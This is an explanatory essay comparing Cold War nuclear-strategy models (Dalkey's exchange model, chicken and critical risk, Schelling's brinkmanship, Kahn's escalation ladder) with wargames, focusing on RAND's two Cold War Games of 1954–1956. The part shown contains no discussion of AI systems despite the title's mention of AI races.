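# Cold War wargames that contradicted models of nuclear strategy, and what they suggest for models of AI races

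## Wargames, formal models and how one can contradict the other

During the Cold War, American strategists studied nuclear war with formal models and wargames. A formal model describes a conflict using stated assumptions and mathematics, from which an analyst derives conclusions. In a wargame, people play opposing decision-makers, and their choices affect what happens next. Both influenced doctrine, the official statement of how a country means to use its forces, which often rests on an unstated model of the opponent. In several games between the 1950s and the 1980s, players did what the models or doctrine had ruled out, or ran into a problem that the models had omitted. Researchers now use both models and games to study the competition to build powerful AI, and the Cold War cases show what can happen when the two disagree.

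### Why nuclear strategy relied on models and games

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, when no other country had them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so nobody has commanded forces in a war where both sides used them. *Politically unthinkable?* (Michaels, 2024) recounts how Alain Enthoven, the civilian head of the Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis in the 1960s, answered an Air Force officer who doubted his advice on war plans: "General, I have fought just as many nuclear wars as you have."

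Scientists could use nuclear physics, past experience and weapons tests to estimate the immediate damage from nuclear weapons, according to the US National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Analysts could also count missiles and bombers and calculate how many would survive an attack. They could not observe how leaders would decide to use the weapons, or whether those leaders would stop after the first few, so models relied on assumptions. One common method the National Academies describe, first-strike stability analysis, compares the forces each side would have left if one struck first with those each would have left if the other did. It addresses how tempting it would be to strike first in a crisis, but omits everything else that might influence a government.

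Michaels still thinks Enthoven's retort is misleading. The Berlin blockade, the Korean War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and many other conflicts involved nuclear powers, and in each of them leaders refrained from using nuclear weapons. Strategists' scenarios usually start from a decision to use them, and so skip the hardest step. That objection to the scenarios is fair, but the crises are evidence only about restraint. Strategists had little besides models and games for studying what would happen after a nuclear weapon was used.

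### Deterrence, escalation and the nuclear threshold

Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain. A government that would like to seize its neighbour's territory holds back because it expects to lose more than it would win. It has to believe the threat, and nuclear threats are hard to believe because a country that carries one out may bring the same destruction on itself. Much of the strategists' mathematics dealt with this problem.

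Escalation is an increase in the violence or extent of a conflict. A government can escalate deliberately, by bringing in heavier weapons or attacking a second country, or by accident, for instance when a patrol fires on the wrong ship and the other side shoots back. A conflict crosses the nuclear threshold when someone first uses a nuclear weapon. In theory, the result could be a limited nuclear war, in which the two sides stop short of all-out attack. Whether a nuclear war could stay limited was among the most disputed questions of the Cold War.

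NATO, the Western alliance, had to state in its doctrine roughly where the threshold for using nuclear weapons lay. In the mid-1950s it adopted "massive retaliation", under which it would answer a general war with nuclear weapons. Michaels explains that if NATO reserved this threat for the largest attacks, it might encourage smaller ones, but if it threatened nuclear war over a border raid, few would believe it. Its 1957 strategic concept therefore allowed that NATO might meet incursions and local attacks without nuclear weapons. "Flexible response" raised the threshold further in the 1960s, so that even a large Soviet attack did not necessarily call for nuclear weapons if NATO had enough conventional forces.

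### How a wargame runs

*An Introduction to Wargaming and Its Uses* (Perla and Barrett, 1985), written for the US Navy, defines a wargame as a model or simulation of warfare that doesn't involve actual forces and in which events and the decisions of players on opposing sides affect each other. Perla later dropped the words "opposing sides", which, as the Naval Postgraduate School notes, suggested that a game has only two players.

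Most Cold War games had two playing teams. Blue played the United States and its allies, and Red played the Soviet Union or another opponent. A Control team of umpires ran the scenario, passed messages, played all other countries and ruled on outcomes. *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) describes the procedure, based on three decades of practice at RAND, a research organisation in California that advised the US military.

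Control first writes a scenario, usually set six months to two years in the future, that leaves each side at least two reasonable ways to respond. Each team has at least three or four members and at most about fifteen. It receives a description of its situation, a fact book on the forces and other instruments both sides command, and instructions for making moves.

At the start of a turn, the game clock is stopped, and Blue and Red debate in separate rooms for three or four hours. A team may ask Control for more information, which Control supplies if a real government would have had it. By the deadline, each team writes down its orders to the forces and agencies it commands, its public and private messages, and any conditional instructions, such as which bridges to destroy if the enemy crosses a certain river. Teams do not decide how well the attacks they order go.

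Control then takes the papers from both rooms and spends about as long again working out the combined result of the moves. It rules on any fighting, decides how other countries respond, and moves the clock forward by minutes, hours or days. It should not skip past a moment when a team would have wanted to change course. To start the next turn, Control gives each team a separate written account of the new situation, which should include only what that side would be likely to know. A game usually has three or four turns, so each team makes only three or four rounds of decisions in a crisis that lasts for weeks on the game clock.

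Afterwards everyone meets to discuss what each team did and why, and the organisers may write an after-action report, which describes the game and its findings. Nearly everyone who had taken part thought the discussion was perhaps the most valuable part, according to *Political Gaming* (Bloomfield, 1959), a paper for the US Army War College by an organiser of games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

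Control has considerable power over the result. Under Jones's rules, it can choose any plausible outcome that keeps the players on the problem under study, even if that outcome isn't the most likely one, but it should not leave outcomes to chance. Thomas Schelling, an economist who took part in crisis games with US officials in the early 1960s, told the broadcaster WGBH that Control also gave the teams false information about each other to provoke bolder moves, mostly without success. Anyone reading an account of a game therefore has to distinguish the players' own decisions from Control's influence on them.

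### Free-form games, rule-bound games and exercises

Jones's procedure is for a free-form game, a wargame without a fixed list of moves, in which umpires judge the effects of each move. In a rule-bound game, the designers write down the permitted moves and their consequences beforehand. Bloomfield associates rule-bound games with the nineteenth century, when elaborate rule books determined the outcomes of war games. The *Wargaming Handbook* from NATO's Allied Command Transformation gives the board game Risk as a popular example.

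The rules of such a game are a formal model of how moves lead to results. Players can surprise the designers by choosing moves the designers thought foolish, but they cannot make a move the rules do not list, and the rules determine how every battle comes out. In a free-form game, a player can propose a move nobody foresaw, and Control has to respond. The result then depends on the umpires' judgement, and other umpires might have ruled differently. In *Gaming*, a RAND paper on the uses of games in forecasting, Brewer (1974) rated free-form gaming the hardest type to keep under tight technical control and the most likely to produce new insights. Many games mix the two, with combat tables for the battles and judgement for the diplomacy.

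A scripted military exercise differs from both a wargame and a formal model. In NATO's account, participants in an exercise show how well they follow their training, plans and orders, whereas players in a wargame make independent decisions. If the script of an exercise has a general request nuclear weapons on the fifth day, the staff can learn whether the request reaches the right office, but not whether a real general would have made it. People often call exercises and computer simulations "wargames" too, a usage that CNA, a research centre that works for the US Navy, describes as common and vague. An activity counts as a wargame if the players' own choices change what happens next, even if the organiser feeds in prepared events.

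### Four kinds of gap

A game's outcome is not a forecast, because a few small groups cannot reproduce a government and no two games run alike. Jones, who spent his career on free-form games, wrote that they cannot predict future events with confidence, and NATO's handbook gives the same warning. Some games have come close to later events. Bloomfield recalled that MIT students in 1958 anticipated the rebellion of French settlers and soldiers in Algeria, a move that the umpires found hard to believe. He still thought it rash to claim that games could predict events.

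Brewer separates forecasting, which aims at accuracy, from contingency planning, which needs a range of possible events. A game can add to that range without forecasting correctly. If a model implies that leaders will not take a certain step, but well-informed players take it for reasons they can explain, the modeller has reason to investigate. RAND's staff argued in 1964 about how much weight such a result deserves.

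A wargame may contradict a model because the model includes the right parties and options but rests on a false assumption about which options people will choose. For example, Red might give up a disputed island in the model when Blue's fleet arrives, because the island isn't worth the risk of war to Red. In the game, the Red players might send reinforcements because they think a retreat would invite the next threat.

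A model can also leave out a move or an actor, so that something happens in the game that the model doesn't include. For example, a model might allow Blue only to defend an ally or abandon it. In the game, the ally's government, played by Control, might open its own talks with Red and order Blue's troops to leave.

A model with a missing process includes the parties and their options but omits something that happens between a decision and its effect, such as a misread signal, a late message or an order that subordinates carry out wrongly. In a hypothetical model, Blue moves its bombers to remote airfields for safety, and Red correctly understands why. In the wargame, the Red players mistake the same move for preparation for an attack and put their missiles on alert.

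Finally, a model may have the right parts but the wrong value for some quantity. For example, a model might assume that Blue's allies take one day to agree on a nuclear strike, which is soon enough for the strike to halt Red's advance. In the game, the allies might agree only after four days, when Red has already won.

Games are weakest at estimating quantities. Perla and Barrett warn against using them to answer technical or numerical questions, and Jones adds that a small group cannot accurately show how long a large organisation takes to give its advice. The four days in the imaginary game would be a reason to find out how long real consultations have taken, rather than a figure to use in the model.

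One event can also fit several of these descriptions. When the Red players reinforce the island, they may be guarding their reputation, which the modeller assumed they would not do. They may have mistaken Blue's fleet for a routine patrol, in which case the model leaves out a process. Or they may weigh the island against the risk of war as the model supposes but value the island more than it assumes, so that only a number is wrong. The move is the same in all three cases, so an analyst can distinguish them only by learning the players' reasons. For similar reasons, Perla and Barrett advise analysts to concentrate on why players made their decisions, and to be wary of treating each game event as a data point from an experiment.

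### Four questions for each case

Any case in which a game seems to contradict a model raises four questions.

1. What did the model predict?
2. What did the players do?
3. Which kind of gap is that?
4. What else could explain it?

The prediction is easy to find when an analyst derived it on paper. Doctrine seldom includes an explicit one, so a historian has to work out how the opponent must behave for the doctrine to succeed. Without a definite prediction, a surprising game contradicts only someone's expectations. To establish what the players did, the historian needs a record of their moves, separate from Control's rulings and the lessons the organisers drew afterwards. The kind of gap between the prediction and the players' conduct determines whether a modeller would have to change an assumption about choice, the list of moves and parties, a mechanism, or a number. Sometimes there is no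 gap, because the model never covered the situation the players faced.

A game's result usually has many other possible explanations. Players know that nobody will die, and Perla and Barrett quote Admiral Arleigh Burke's remark that nobody can duplicate the strain on a commander making decisions in combat. Red teams were mostly American, and Bloomfield doubted that Americans would react as leaders from a very different culture would. The scenario may also have pushed the players towards the result. Michaels reports that when wargames did reach nuclear use, the designers had often made the scenario less realistic to meet their clients' demands. The form of the game also matters. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND built separate games about the Cold War. The mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists held back. *Moral Choices Without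 Moral Language* (2021) attributes this difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game.

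## What the nuclear strategists' models assumed

American strategists developed most of their models of nuclear war between about 1950 and 1965. Exchange models calculate the damage that two arsenals could do to each other. The game of chicken represents a crisis in which each side hopes the other will yield. Thomas Schelling explained how governments could pressure each other by raising their shared risk of war, and Herman Kahn, a physicist who had worked at RAND, described escalation as a ladder that governments climb one rung at a time. The mathematics in these models is simple and mostly sound. The later games gave reason to doubt the models' assumptions about what leaders want and how well leaders understand and control events.

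### Exchange models

An exchange model starts from the number of weapons on each side and the probability that a weapon destroys its target. Each side divides its weapons between counterforce attacks on the enemy's weapons and countervalue attacks on the enemy's cities and industry. The analyst then calculates how many weapons survive and how much damage each side suffers.

*Solvable Nuclear War Models* (Dalkey, 1964) presents a very simple model, designed as the last step in a family of RAND models for planning strategic operations. Dalkey called it a war game, although it has equations instead of players. He began with a dilemma that arises once both sides can do unacceptable damage to each other. If both attack only weapons, neither gains much. If one attacks cities while the other attacks weapons, the first wins and the second suffers unacceptable damage. Attacking cities is therefore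 never the worse choice, and it is the better one if the enemy attacks weapons. Both sides reason this way, so both attack cities and are ruined. Dalkey noted that people had used this analysis to show that nuclear war was irrational and so unlikely, but that it equally implied that a war would probably be catastrophic if it came.

He thought the analysis left something out. A government that has a critical level of damage should care more about each further loss as it approaches that level. Dalkey called this "increasing concern" and wrote it into each side's payoff:

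payoff = enemy's damage − own damage − A ÷ (C − own damage)

C is the critical level, and A sets the weight of the concern. In his example, C is 100 targets and A is 1,000, so the last term subtracts 20 from a side's payoff when that side has lost 50 targets, 100 when it has lost 90, and 1,000 when it has lost 99.

Each side in the example has 150 missiles. A missile has a 0.2 probability of destroying an enemy missile and always destroys a city or industrial target. Even if Red fired all its missiles at Blue's, 120 of Blue's would survive, enough to push Red past its critical level. Yet the model has an equilibrium, a pair of choices in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Each side aims 37.5% of its missiles at the other's missiles and the rest at cities and industry. Each loses 87 cities and industrial targets, a terrible loss but below the critical level. When Dalkey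 doubled the probability of destroying a missile to 0.4, both sides suffered less, and a side that departed from its best choice lost more by doing so. He found that without the term for increasing concern, the model had either no equilibrium or one in which both sides suffered unacceptable damage.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each side can destroy at least some of the other's weapons.
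- Each side has a critical level of damage, and its concern rises steeply as it gets close.
- Each side knows the other's forces and values well enough to work out its own best choice.
- Both sides fire once, at the same time, and their forces carry out the chosen plan exactly.

Dalkey himself doubted the assumption about concern. He could not establish from the literature on military policy that it held, particularly for Soviet leaders, and some of that literature suggested that a government that had lost nearly everything would hardly care about one more city. If concern decreases in this way, both sides can prefer an outcome in which both suffer more damage. Dalkey considered that unreasonable in a war, but that is a claim about what leaders ought to want. The model also starts after deterrence has failed, so it cannot explain why anyone would fire. A wargame could show whether players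 divide their missiles as the equilibrium requires, but it could hardly show how much a real government would care about losing its eighty-eighth target.

### Chicken and critical risk

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. Strategists saw the same structure in a crisis, where each government can stand firm or yield, and both suffer most if neither yields.

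Suppose winning is worth w to a player, yielding is worth s, and disaster is worth d. If standing firm leads to disaster with probability p, its average payoff is (1 − p)w + pd. The player does at least as well by standing firm as by yielding while

p ≤ (w − s) ÷ (w − d).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the highest probability of disaster at which the player has no reason to yield. With w = 10, s = 0 and d = −90, it is 10 ÷ 100, or 0.10. At that risk, standing firm gives a nine-in-ten chance of gaining 10 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 90, so its average payoff is zero, the same as the payoff from yielding.

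The critical risk depends on d, the value of disaster. If d is −40, the critical risk doubles to 0.20, and if d is −990, it falls to 0.01. It also depends on how much a player loses by yielding. With d still at −90, a player who would lose 10 by backing down has a critical risk of 0.20. As long as d is finite, the critical risk is above zero, so a player who follows the model will always accept some chance of nuclear war in order to win.

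Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, used the term for a closely related decision. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he considered a Soviet government that can either wait or launch an all-out attack. If it waits, either peace continues or the United States strikes first. The formula is the same, with peace in place of winning, a Soviet first strike in place of yielding, and an American first strike in place of disaster. It gives the highest probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would still rather wait.

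He used the formula to show how a weapon meant to deter an attack could have the opposite effect. His example was a plan to base American missiles in Europe at fixed sites that a surprise attack could easily destroy. To use invented numbers, suppose Soviet leaders value peace at 0, striking first at −50 and being struck first at −100, so their critical risk is 0.5. The new missiles would hardly change the value of striking first, because a Soviet surprise attack would destroy most of them, but they would make being struck first much worse, say −200. The critical risk then falls to 0.25, and Soviet leaders might attack in response to a much less certain warning. The missiles would also make striking first more attractive to the United States, which could increase the Soviet fear of an attack.

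These calculations use American estimates of what Soviet leaders want, which Ellsberg stressed were uncertain. He wrote that the Soviet Union might attack even if waiting looked better in the calculations, because the estimates could be wrong, circumstances could change, or Soviet behaviour could be impulsive, badly coordinated or the work of subordinates acting without authority. He described the scheme as "at most" a "machine for asking useful questions".

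Ellsberg had already considered how one side might change the other's estimate of the risk. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture he gave in 1959, describes a threatener whose victim can resist or comply. To make the threat believable, the threatener can bind himself to act, or stake something that he will forfeit if he doesn't. He can also make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational himself. All four methods raise the victim's estimate of the probability of punishment. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail was an art, because the payoffs and risks were subjective and logic could not settle them.

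Chicken also doesn't predict which side will yield. If both players have the payoffs in the first example, there is one equilibrium in which Blue stands firm and Red yields, and another in which Red stands firm and Blue yields. If yielding is worth 0 whatever the other side does, there is a third, in which each player stands firm with probability 0.10 and disaster follows one time in a hundred. So a wargame is consistent with the model whether Red or Blue backs down. To show that a wargame contradicted the model, an analyst would have to know what the players thought was at stake and how likely they thought disaster was.

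The choice of payoffs can reverse a model's advice. Field (2014) recounts in *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn't Occur* that the mathematician John von Neumann saw the American-Soviet confrontation as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, and concluded that the United States should attack immediately. The two countries then went four decades without a nuclear war, and Field argues that self-interested, rational choice cannot explain why. Ellsberg's table suggests a narrower explanation, which is that von Neumann may have had the wrong payoffs rather than the wrong theory of choice. A government that prefers peace to even a successful first strike can be entirely self-interested and still wait, provided it doesn't think an attack is likely.

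### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling argued that a government could make nuclear threats believable by taking a step that makes a crisis harder to control, such as sending troops into a disputed city. Both sides then face a greater chance of a war that neither wants, so the government need not threaten to start an all-out war on purpose. Jervis (2016) explains in *Thomas C. Schelling* that even a losing conventional defence could deter an attacker, because any large battle might escalate by accident.

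*We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) describes brinkmanship as "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". A leader who could still choose would never carry out the threat, so the leader has to give up control over whether disaster happens while keeping control over how likely it is. This is hard because the likelihood also depends on pilots, ship captains and the other government.

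Political scientists later put the idea into a formal model. *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (Powell 2003) sets out a version in which the risk of disaster rises for as long as a crisis lasts, and each state decides when to quit. A state's resolve is the largest risk it would run to win, which is the same as its critical risk. Powell compares the contest to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everyone pays the second-highest bid. The state willing to hold out longer wins, and both states run the risk that has built up by the time the other quits.

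Two of Powell's results matter for interpreting wargames. First, if both states know which of them has more resolve, there is no crisis, because the weaker one yields before running any risk. Crises happen only when each side thinks it may be able to outlast the other. Second, states stop well short of their critical risk. In one of Powell's illustrations, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 0.10 or less. A state whose own resolve is 0.10 then runs a risk of only about 0.015, because holding out longer would add danger without guaranteeing a win. Powell points out that the theory therefore predicts leaders' reluctance to run risks, which some historians have taken as evidence against it. For the same reason, cautious play in a wargame does not refute the theory.

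The formal version assumes that payoffs stay the same throughout the crisis, that a state can influence the risk only by choosing when to stop, and that each state acts as one decision-maker. The usual example of the strategy, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, fits these assumptions badly. The United States blockaded Cuba to force the Soviet Union to remove its missiles. According to Dixit and colleagues, the US Navy enforced the blockade with some moderation, and this seems to have encouraged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to ask for more. He first offered in a private letter to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade, then sent a public letter that also demanded the removal of American missiles from Turkey. President Kennedy's advisers decided that Khrushchev had written the first letter himself and that hard-liners had forced the second on him, or that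 he had lost control, but the Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both.

*We Haven't Got But One More Day* (2019), an earlier version of the same economists' study, fitted a game-of-chicken model to the crisis and calculated that the probability of nuclear war had reached as high as 60%. It concluded that both sides had lost control of the risk. The figure depends on payoffs and beliefs that the economists inferred from historical accounts, so it is a result of the model rather than a measurement of the danger.

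Schelling's ideas also reached policymakers. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy's national security adviser put one of Schelling's papers in the president's weekend reading. American policy soon changed, although Jervis says nobody can know whether the paper was the cause. He adds that if leaders after 1960 often committed themselves publicly to standing firm, they may have learned the tactic from Schelling. Officials and strategists who had read the theory could likewise act it out in a wargame, and play that matched the theory would then be weak evidence that it describes anyone else.

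### Kahn's escalation ladder

Kahn's escalation ladder has forty-four rungs and six thresholds. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it runs from an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, to "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. The New York Review of Books noted that the Cuban missile crisis reached only rung nine, "Dramatic Military Confrontation", and that the evacuation of cities comes at rung seventeen. According to the publisher's summary of Kahn's *On Escalation* (1965, reissued 2010), governments have decisions to make at each rung before escalation continues.

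Kahn described the escalation ladder as a list of options that would help analysts study how crises grow and subside. Many paths led from a minor crisis to all-out war, and no government had to follow any of them to the end. In passages collected by the Hudson Institute, he explained that either side in a limited conflict could usually win by increasing its effort, if the other did not match it. Fear that the enemy would react, or overreact, usually held both sides back. Kahn's ladder therefore includes Schelling's competition in risk, but gives governments more points at which they can stop.

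The ladder on its own predicts very little, since almost any sequence of events fits somewhere on it. Kahn made more definite claims about the nuclear threshold, which he thought was clearer and easier for both sides to understand than any other limit in war. He expected governments with reliable command systems to be extraordinarily cautious after a first nuclear explosion rather than respond blindly. But he thought that two or three uses would weaken the threshold, and that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third use than after the first. Players can partly test these claims in a game if Control lets the crisis continue after the first weapon is used.

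This way of thinking led many strategists to a stronger belief, that one side could climb a rung, signal that it wanted to go no further, and stop the war there. The political scientist Bernard Brodie, also at RAND, came close to this view. In *Escalation and the Nuclear Option* (1965), he argued that using a few nuclear weapons on the battlefield was at least as likely to check a war as to expand it, and pointed out that people who believed the opposite relied entirely on intuition. He reasoned that because everyone feared nuclear weapons, nobody would fire them automatically, even in reply to the enemy's use of them. NATO's later doctrine of deliberate escalation, which the Proud Prophet exercise tested in 1983, relied on a similar hope.

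Brodie's evidence was mainly Soviet caution over Berlin and Cuba. Prospect suggests that the peaceful end of the Cuban crisis helped make Kahn's step-by-step picture believable. But neither crisis shows whether a war would stop after the first nuclear weapon was used.

Brodie objected to the "firebreak" theory, which held that a war would stay limited if both sides avoided nuclear weapons, because it required the enemy to believe it too. The same objection applies to his own proposal. A small nuclear strike can signal restraint only if the other side sees it as small and expects the war to stay limited. Yet Brodie thought Soviet leaders still assumed that any open fighting with the United States would become a general war almost at once. He also recognised that if each side answered the other quickly, their deliberate steps could produce an escalation that neither government could control.

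### Schelling's doubts and the assumptions that play could test

Schelling never thought that deduction could settle these questions. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he assumed rational behaviour because it helped him develop theory, and warned that the results might be either a good approximation of reality or "a caricature". In a later chapter that Field quotes, he wrote that when two sides have both common and conflicting interests, an analyst cannot work out by logic alone even how they ought to play. He called part of the subject "necessarily empirical" and game theory "badly underdeveloped from the experimental side". In a 1980 preface, he said he had been mistaken to hope that game theorists would turn to practical problems.

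Schelling wanted experiments to fill some of the gap. He was already helping to run crisis games with officials, and in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* (1961) he proposed a research game more formal than the political games then in use. He thought play might disprove, for example, the idea that both sides in a limited war must accept the same limits. He observed that "the same" might mean nothing unless the designer gave both sides matching moves and scores. Schelling also believed such games could produce empirical evidence, and he recorded his disagreement with Kahn and the RAND analyst Irwin Mann, who had discussed the question.

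Games can test the models' assumptions about how people decide, several of which the strategists themselves had questioned.

| Assumption | Models that rely on it | Play that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs: each side can estimate what the other wants and fears | Exchange models and estimates of an opponent's critical risk; Schelling's competition allows uncertainty about resolve | Red accepts a risk that Blue was sure it would refuse, and can explain why |
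| Unified actors: one mind decides for each side, and its forces obey | All four | A team splits, an ally goes its own way, or a commander acts without orders |
| Legible signals: each side understands what the other's moves mean | The threat that leaves something to chance, and the ladder | Red takes a limited strike for the start of an all-out attack |
| Controllable steps: leaders can decide how far to go and then stop | The ladder, and the "controlled" part of a shared risk | Both teams want to stop, but the war keeps growing |

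## RAND's two Cold War Games, 1954–1956

In 1954, before most of these models appeared in print, mathematicians at RAND built a rule-bound game about the Cold War. RAND's social scientists thought the design ridiculous, so they built a free-form game to replace it and defiantly gave it the same name, the Cold War Game (COW). The international security scholar John Emery reconstructed both games from RAND's archives in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*. He attributes the social scientists' nuclear restraint to the realism of their game, but differences in the rules may explain as much.

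### The mathematicians' game

Alexander Mood and Olaf Helmer, both of RAND's mathematics division, guided the design. Mood argued in 1954 that wargaming could now solve problems that people had thought only expert judgement could solve. Helmer suggested that one player could follow a prescribed American strategy while the others reacted as other countries would. The outcome would then predict the strategy's real-world results. Political experts could help set up the model and supply its data, but Helmer did not want them to use their intuition during play. He compared a player to an "analogue computer", which receives stimuli from its surroundings and produces strategic decisions.

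The game had nineteen countries, with simple economies based on five commodities. Each player represented a centre of power rather than a single country, and together the players managed all nineteen. They could trade, form alliances and take control of countries. They could use underground organisations to start strikes, sabotage armies or overthrow governments. They could also acquire foreign bases, station forces abroad and fight with conventional or atomic weapons. A full game took two weeks.

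Players could see as much of each other's boards as the room allowed. The staff of RAND's systems research laboratory, where the game took place, objected that this turned it into "just a game" and prevented the referees from controlling what each player knew. Players could still hide their plans, but seeing each other's forces removed much of the uncertainty about an opponent's strength that can cause false alarms in a real crisis.

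The designers also fixed the effects of a hydrogen bomb in advance. Two rows of their table read as follows:

| Attack | When it applies | Capital lost | Population lost | Military forces lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Nobody has hit the attacker earlier that year, or the target the year before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Level 2 | Otherwise | 30% | 15% | 15% |

A level 3 attack always destroyed 60% of capital, 40% of the population and 30% of military forces. It is unclear from the surviving records when a player could make one. After any attack, a quarter of the target's effective population had to spend the next year in emergency service. If a country suffered several attacks in one year, only the highest losses counted.

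These rules could give an advantage to the side that struck first. If the United States made a level 1 attack on an undamaged Soviet Union, the Soviet Union would lose half its capital and 30% of its population and forces. If the Soviet Union struck back that year, its attack would fall under level 2 because it had already been hit, and the United States would lose 30% of its capital and 15% of its population and forces. Further attacks at the same level that year would add no damage. Only at level 3 did the order of the attacks make no difference.

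The table leaves out most of what makes nuclear war frightening. Every attack succeeds and does exactly the damage listed. The table also omits fallout on neighbouring countries and the possibility that a government loses command of its forces. Emery adds that the game had no accidental or unauthorised launches. By making the damage from nuclear war moderate and predictable, the designers raised the players' critical risk.

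### How the mathematicians' game went nuclear

The minutes of a RAND meeting in May 1954 describe an early play in which the United States and the Soviet Union both opened with hydrogen bombs. A third player, running an imaginary Middle Eastern power, then occupied both countries. A two-sided exchange model such as Dalkey's cannot produce this result because it has no third party. But the occupation was possible only because the game's rules allowed it, so it is little evidence of what would follow a real nuclear war.

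By contrast, the last play began in the present and ran for about two years of game time before atomic war broke out and the game ended. Emery describes the mathematicians as quick to launch nuclear weapons, which fits the early play much better than the last one. The advantage of striking first might explain the early play, but the table comes from a 1955 document, and the rules may have been different a year earlier.

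The social scientists attacked the game as unrealistic. In a memo of January 1955, Helmer replied that this criticism was largely misplaced, because the designers had never tried to make the details realistic or claimed that they were. The only political scientist among the players complained that the game allowed no real political action. Helmer admitted that this objection would be "devastating if justified", but pointed out that players had made alliances, threatened and bribed each other, and subverted each other's governments throughout the game.

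Helmer's defence is reasonable for a first test of whether a game with many players could work at all. It is harder to reconcile with his hope of predicting the results of American strategy, because those results may depend on details such as the damage from a hydrogen bomb. If the designers never aimed for realism in such details, the players' use of the bomb is poor evidence of what governments would do. RAND came to regard the game as educational rather than as a source of definite scientific results.

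### The social scientists' game

Hans Speier, a German exile who headed RAND's Social Science Division, developed the second game with Herbert Goldhamer and other colleagues. In *The Night Watchman*, a study of Speier's career, Bessner (2013) explains that Speier considered game theory useful but thought its insights were "nonsense" when taken alone. He thought RAND's mathematicians did not appreciate the historical circumstances in which governments made decisions. Speier had worked for several government agencies during the Second World War, and Goldhamer had taken part in the talks to end the Korean War. Both had seen culture, institutions and unexpected events affect policy as much as calculations of power did.

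The designers wanted a game with few rules, in which players had incomplete and sometimes false information, had to deal with unforeseen events, and acted as they thought real leaders would. The players were therefore specialists in the countries they represented. A team submitted each move in writing, with a date, and stated which other governments should know about it. The referees decided whether the move was feasible. They could then keep it secret, leak part or all of it to an opponent, or spread false information about it. They could also return the game to an earlier point and have the teams continue from there with a different move.

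A separate group, the Committee on Nature, introduced events that no government controlled, such as famines, riots, new technologies and the deaths of important people. Goldhamer thought that without it, the game would reduce reality to the actions of governments.

The American team could follow any strategy it thought best, even one that the actual administration would have rejected or that would have been unpopular at home. The other teams had to do what they believed the governments they represented would do. If the Soviet team held back from nuclear war, that partly reflected how American specialists expected Soviet leaders to act.

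The social scientists played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. The first two lasted only a few days and served mainly to work out the design. The third took four weeks in the summer of 1955, and a dozen RAND staff spent about half their time on it. For the fourth, in April 1956, three senior officers from the State Department joined RAND's specialists, and the thirteen participants did almost nothing else for the month. Three people played the United States, three the Soviet Union and three Western Europe. The players could consult economists and physicists, including Herman Kahn, who published his escalation ladder nine years later.

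None of the four rounds went nuclear. Phillips Davison, a RAND social scientist, wrote in 1958 that players felt "a sense of crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. Some had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print and criticised Western leaders for timidity, but in the game they were usually just as cautious as those leaders. Davison added that players judged real foreign policy differently afterwards. In a later version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a graduate student and committed Democrat played the United States. At the end, he burst out that for the first time in his life he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

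Davison belonged to the division that had invented the game and was promoting it, and he wrote more than two years after the last round. His account is still valuable because it compares what people recommended outside the game with what they did in it. The comparison suggests that strategists' published arguments, including those behind the formal models, may not show what they would do if they had to make the decisions themselves.

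### How a friendly Soviet Union divided NATO

In the fourth round, the Soviet team continued to modernise its forces but adopted a "peaceful" foreign policy. It competed with the West through trade, culture and politics, and avoided openly aggressive moves. This caused NATO more trouble than a threat might have done. The American and European players began to question the alliance's whole plan for a war in Europe. They worried about Soviet missiles, the difficulty of defending against them, and the enormous casualties of an atomic war. The European governments refused to increase their military budgets by much until someone convinced them that the new weapons and tactics made sense.

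France was especially difficult for the American players because its government kept changing and they could not rely on its commitments. According to Joseph Goldsen, a RAND social scientist on the American team, the game reproduced the alliance's tensions "almost all too well".

Neither doctrine nor theory covered what the Soviet team did in this game. Under massive retaliation, NATO planned to answer a general war with nuclear weapons, but the Soviet team never started one. Models of nuclear exchange start once war has begun, and models of crisis bargaining start once two sides have made incompatible demands. Neither includes a move where one side becomes friendlier and lets its opponents argue about whether they still need their weapons. The models also treat each side as a single decision-maker, but the Western side in this game was several governments with different budgets and fears.

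Specialists who already believed that NATO was fragile could have produced the same result. RAND staff played all the Western European governments, and they knew how often French cabinets fell. The game therefore cannot show that a friendlier Soviet policy would have divided the alliance. But the players did work out the conditions under which the United States could offer to share nuclear weapons with its allies, and under which the allies could accept. This analysis was useful whether or not the Soviet team had predicted Soviet policy correctly, and in its assessment RAND judged it one of the round's most useful products.

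### Did realism restrain the players?

Emery thinks the social scientists' game was realistic enough for players to feel how serious their decisions were. He draws on Aristotle's idea that good judgement means considering the particular case rather than applying a rule, and David Hume's idea that moral judgement requires sympathy with other people. Players who could imagine the victims of a nuclear attack therefore held back. The mathematicians' game represented victims as percentages, so its players felt no such restraint.

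Emery found no explicit moral argument in the records of either game. He explains this by citing Carol Cohn, who studied American defence intellectuals in the 1980s and found that their technical language made anyone who raised humanitarian concerns seem emotional and inexpert. So the players could have made moral choices without using moral language. But the records would look the same if they had been thinking only about American interests.

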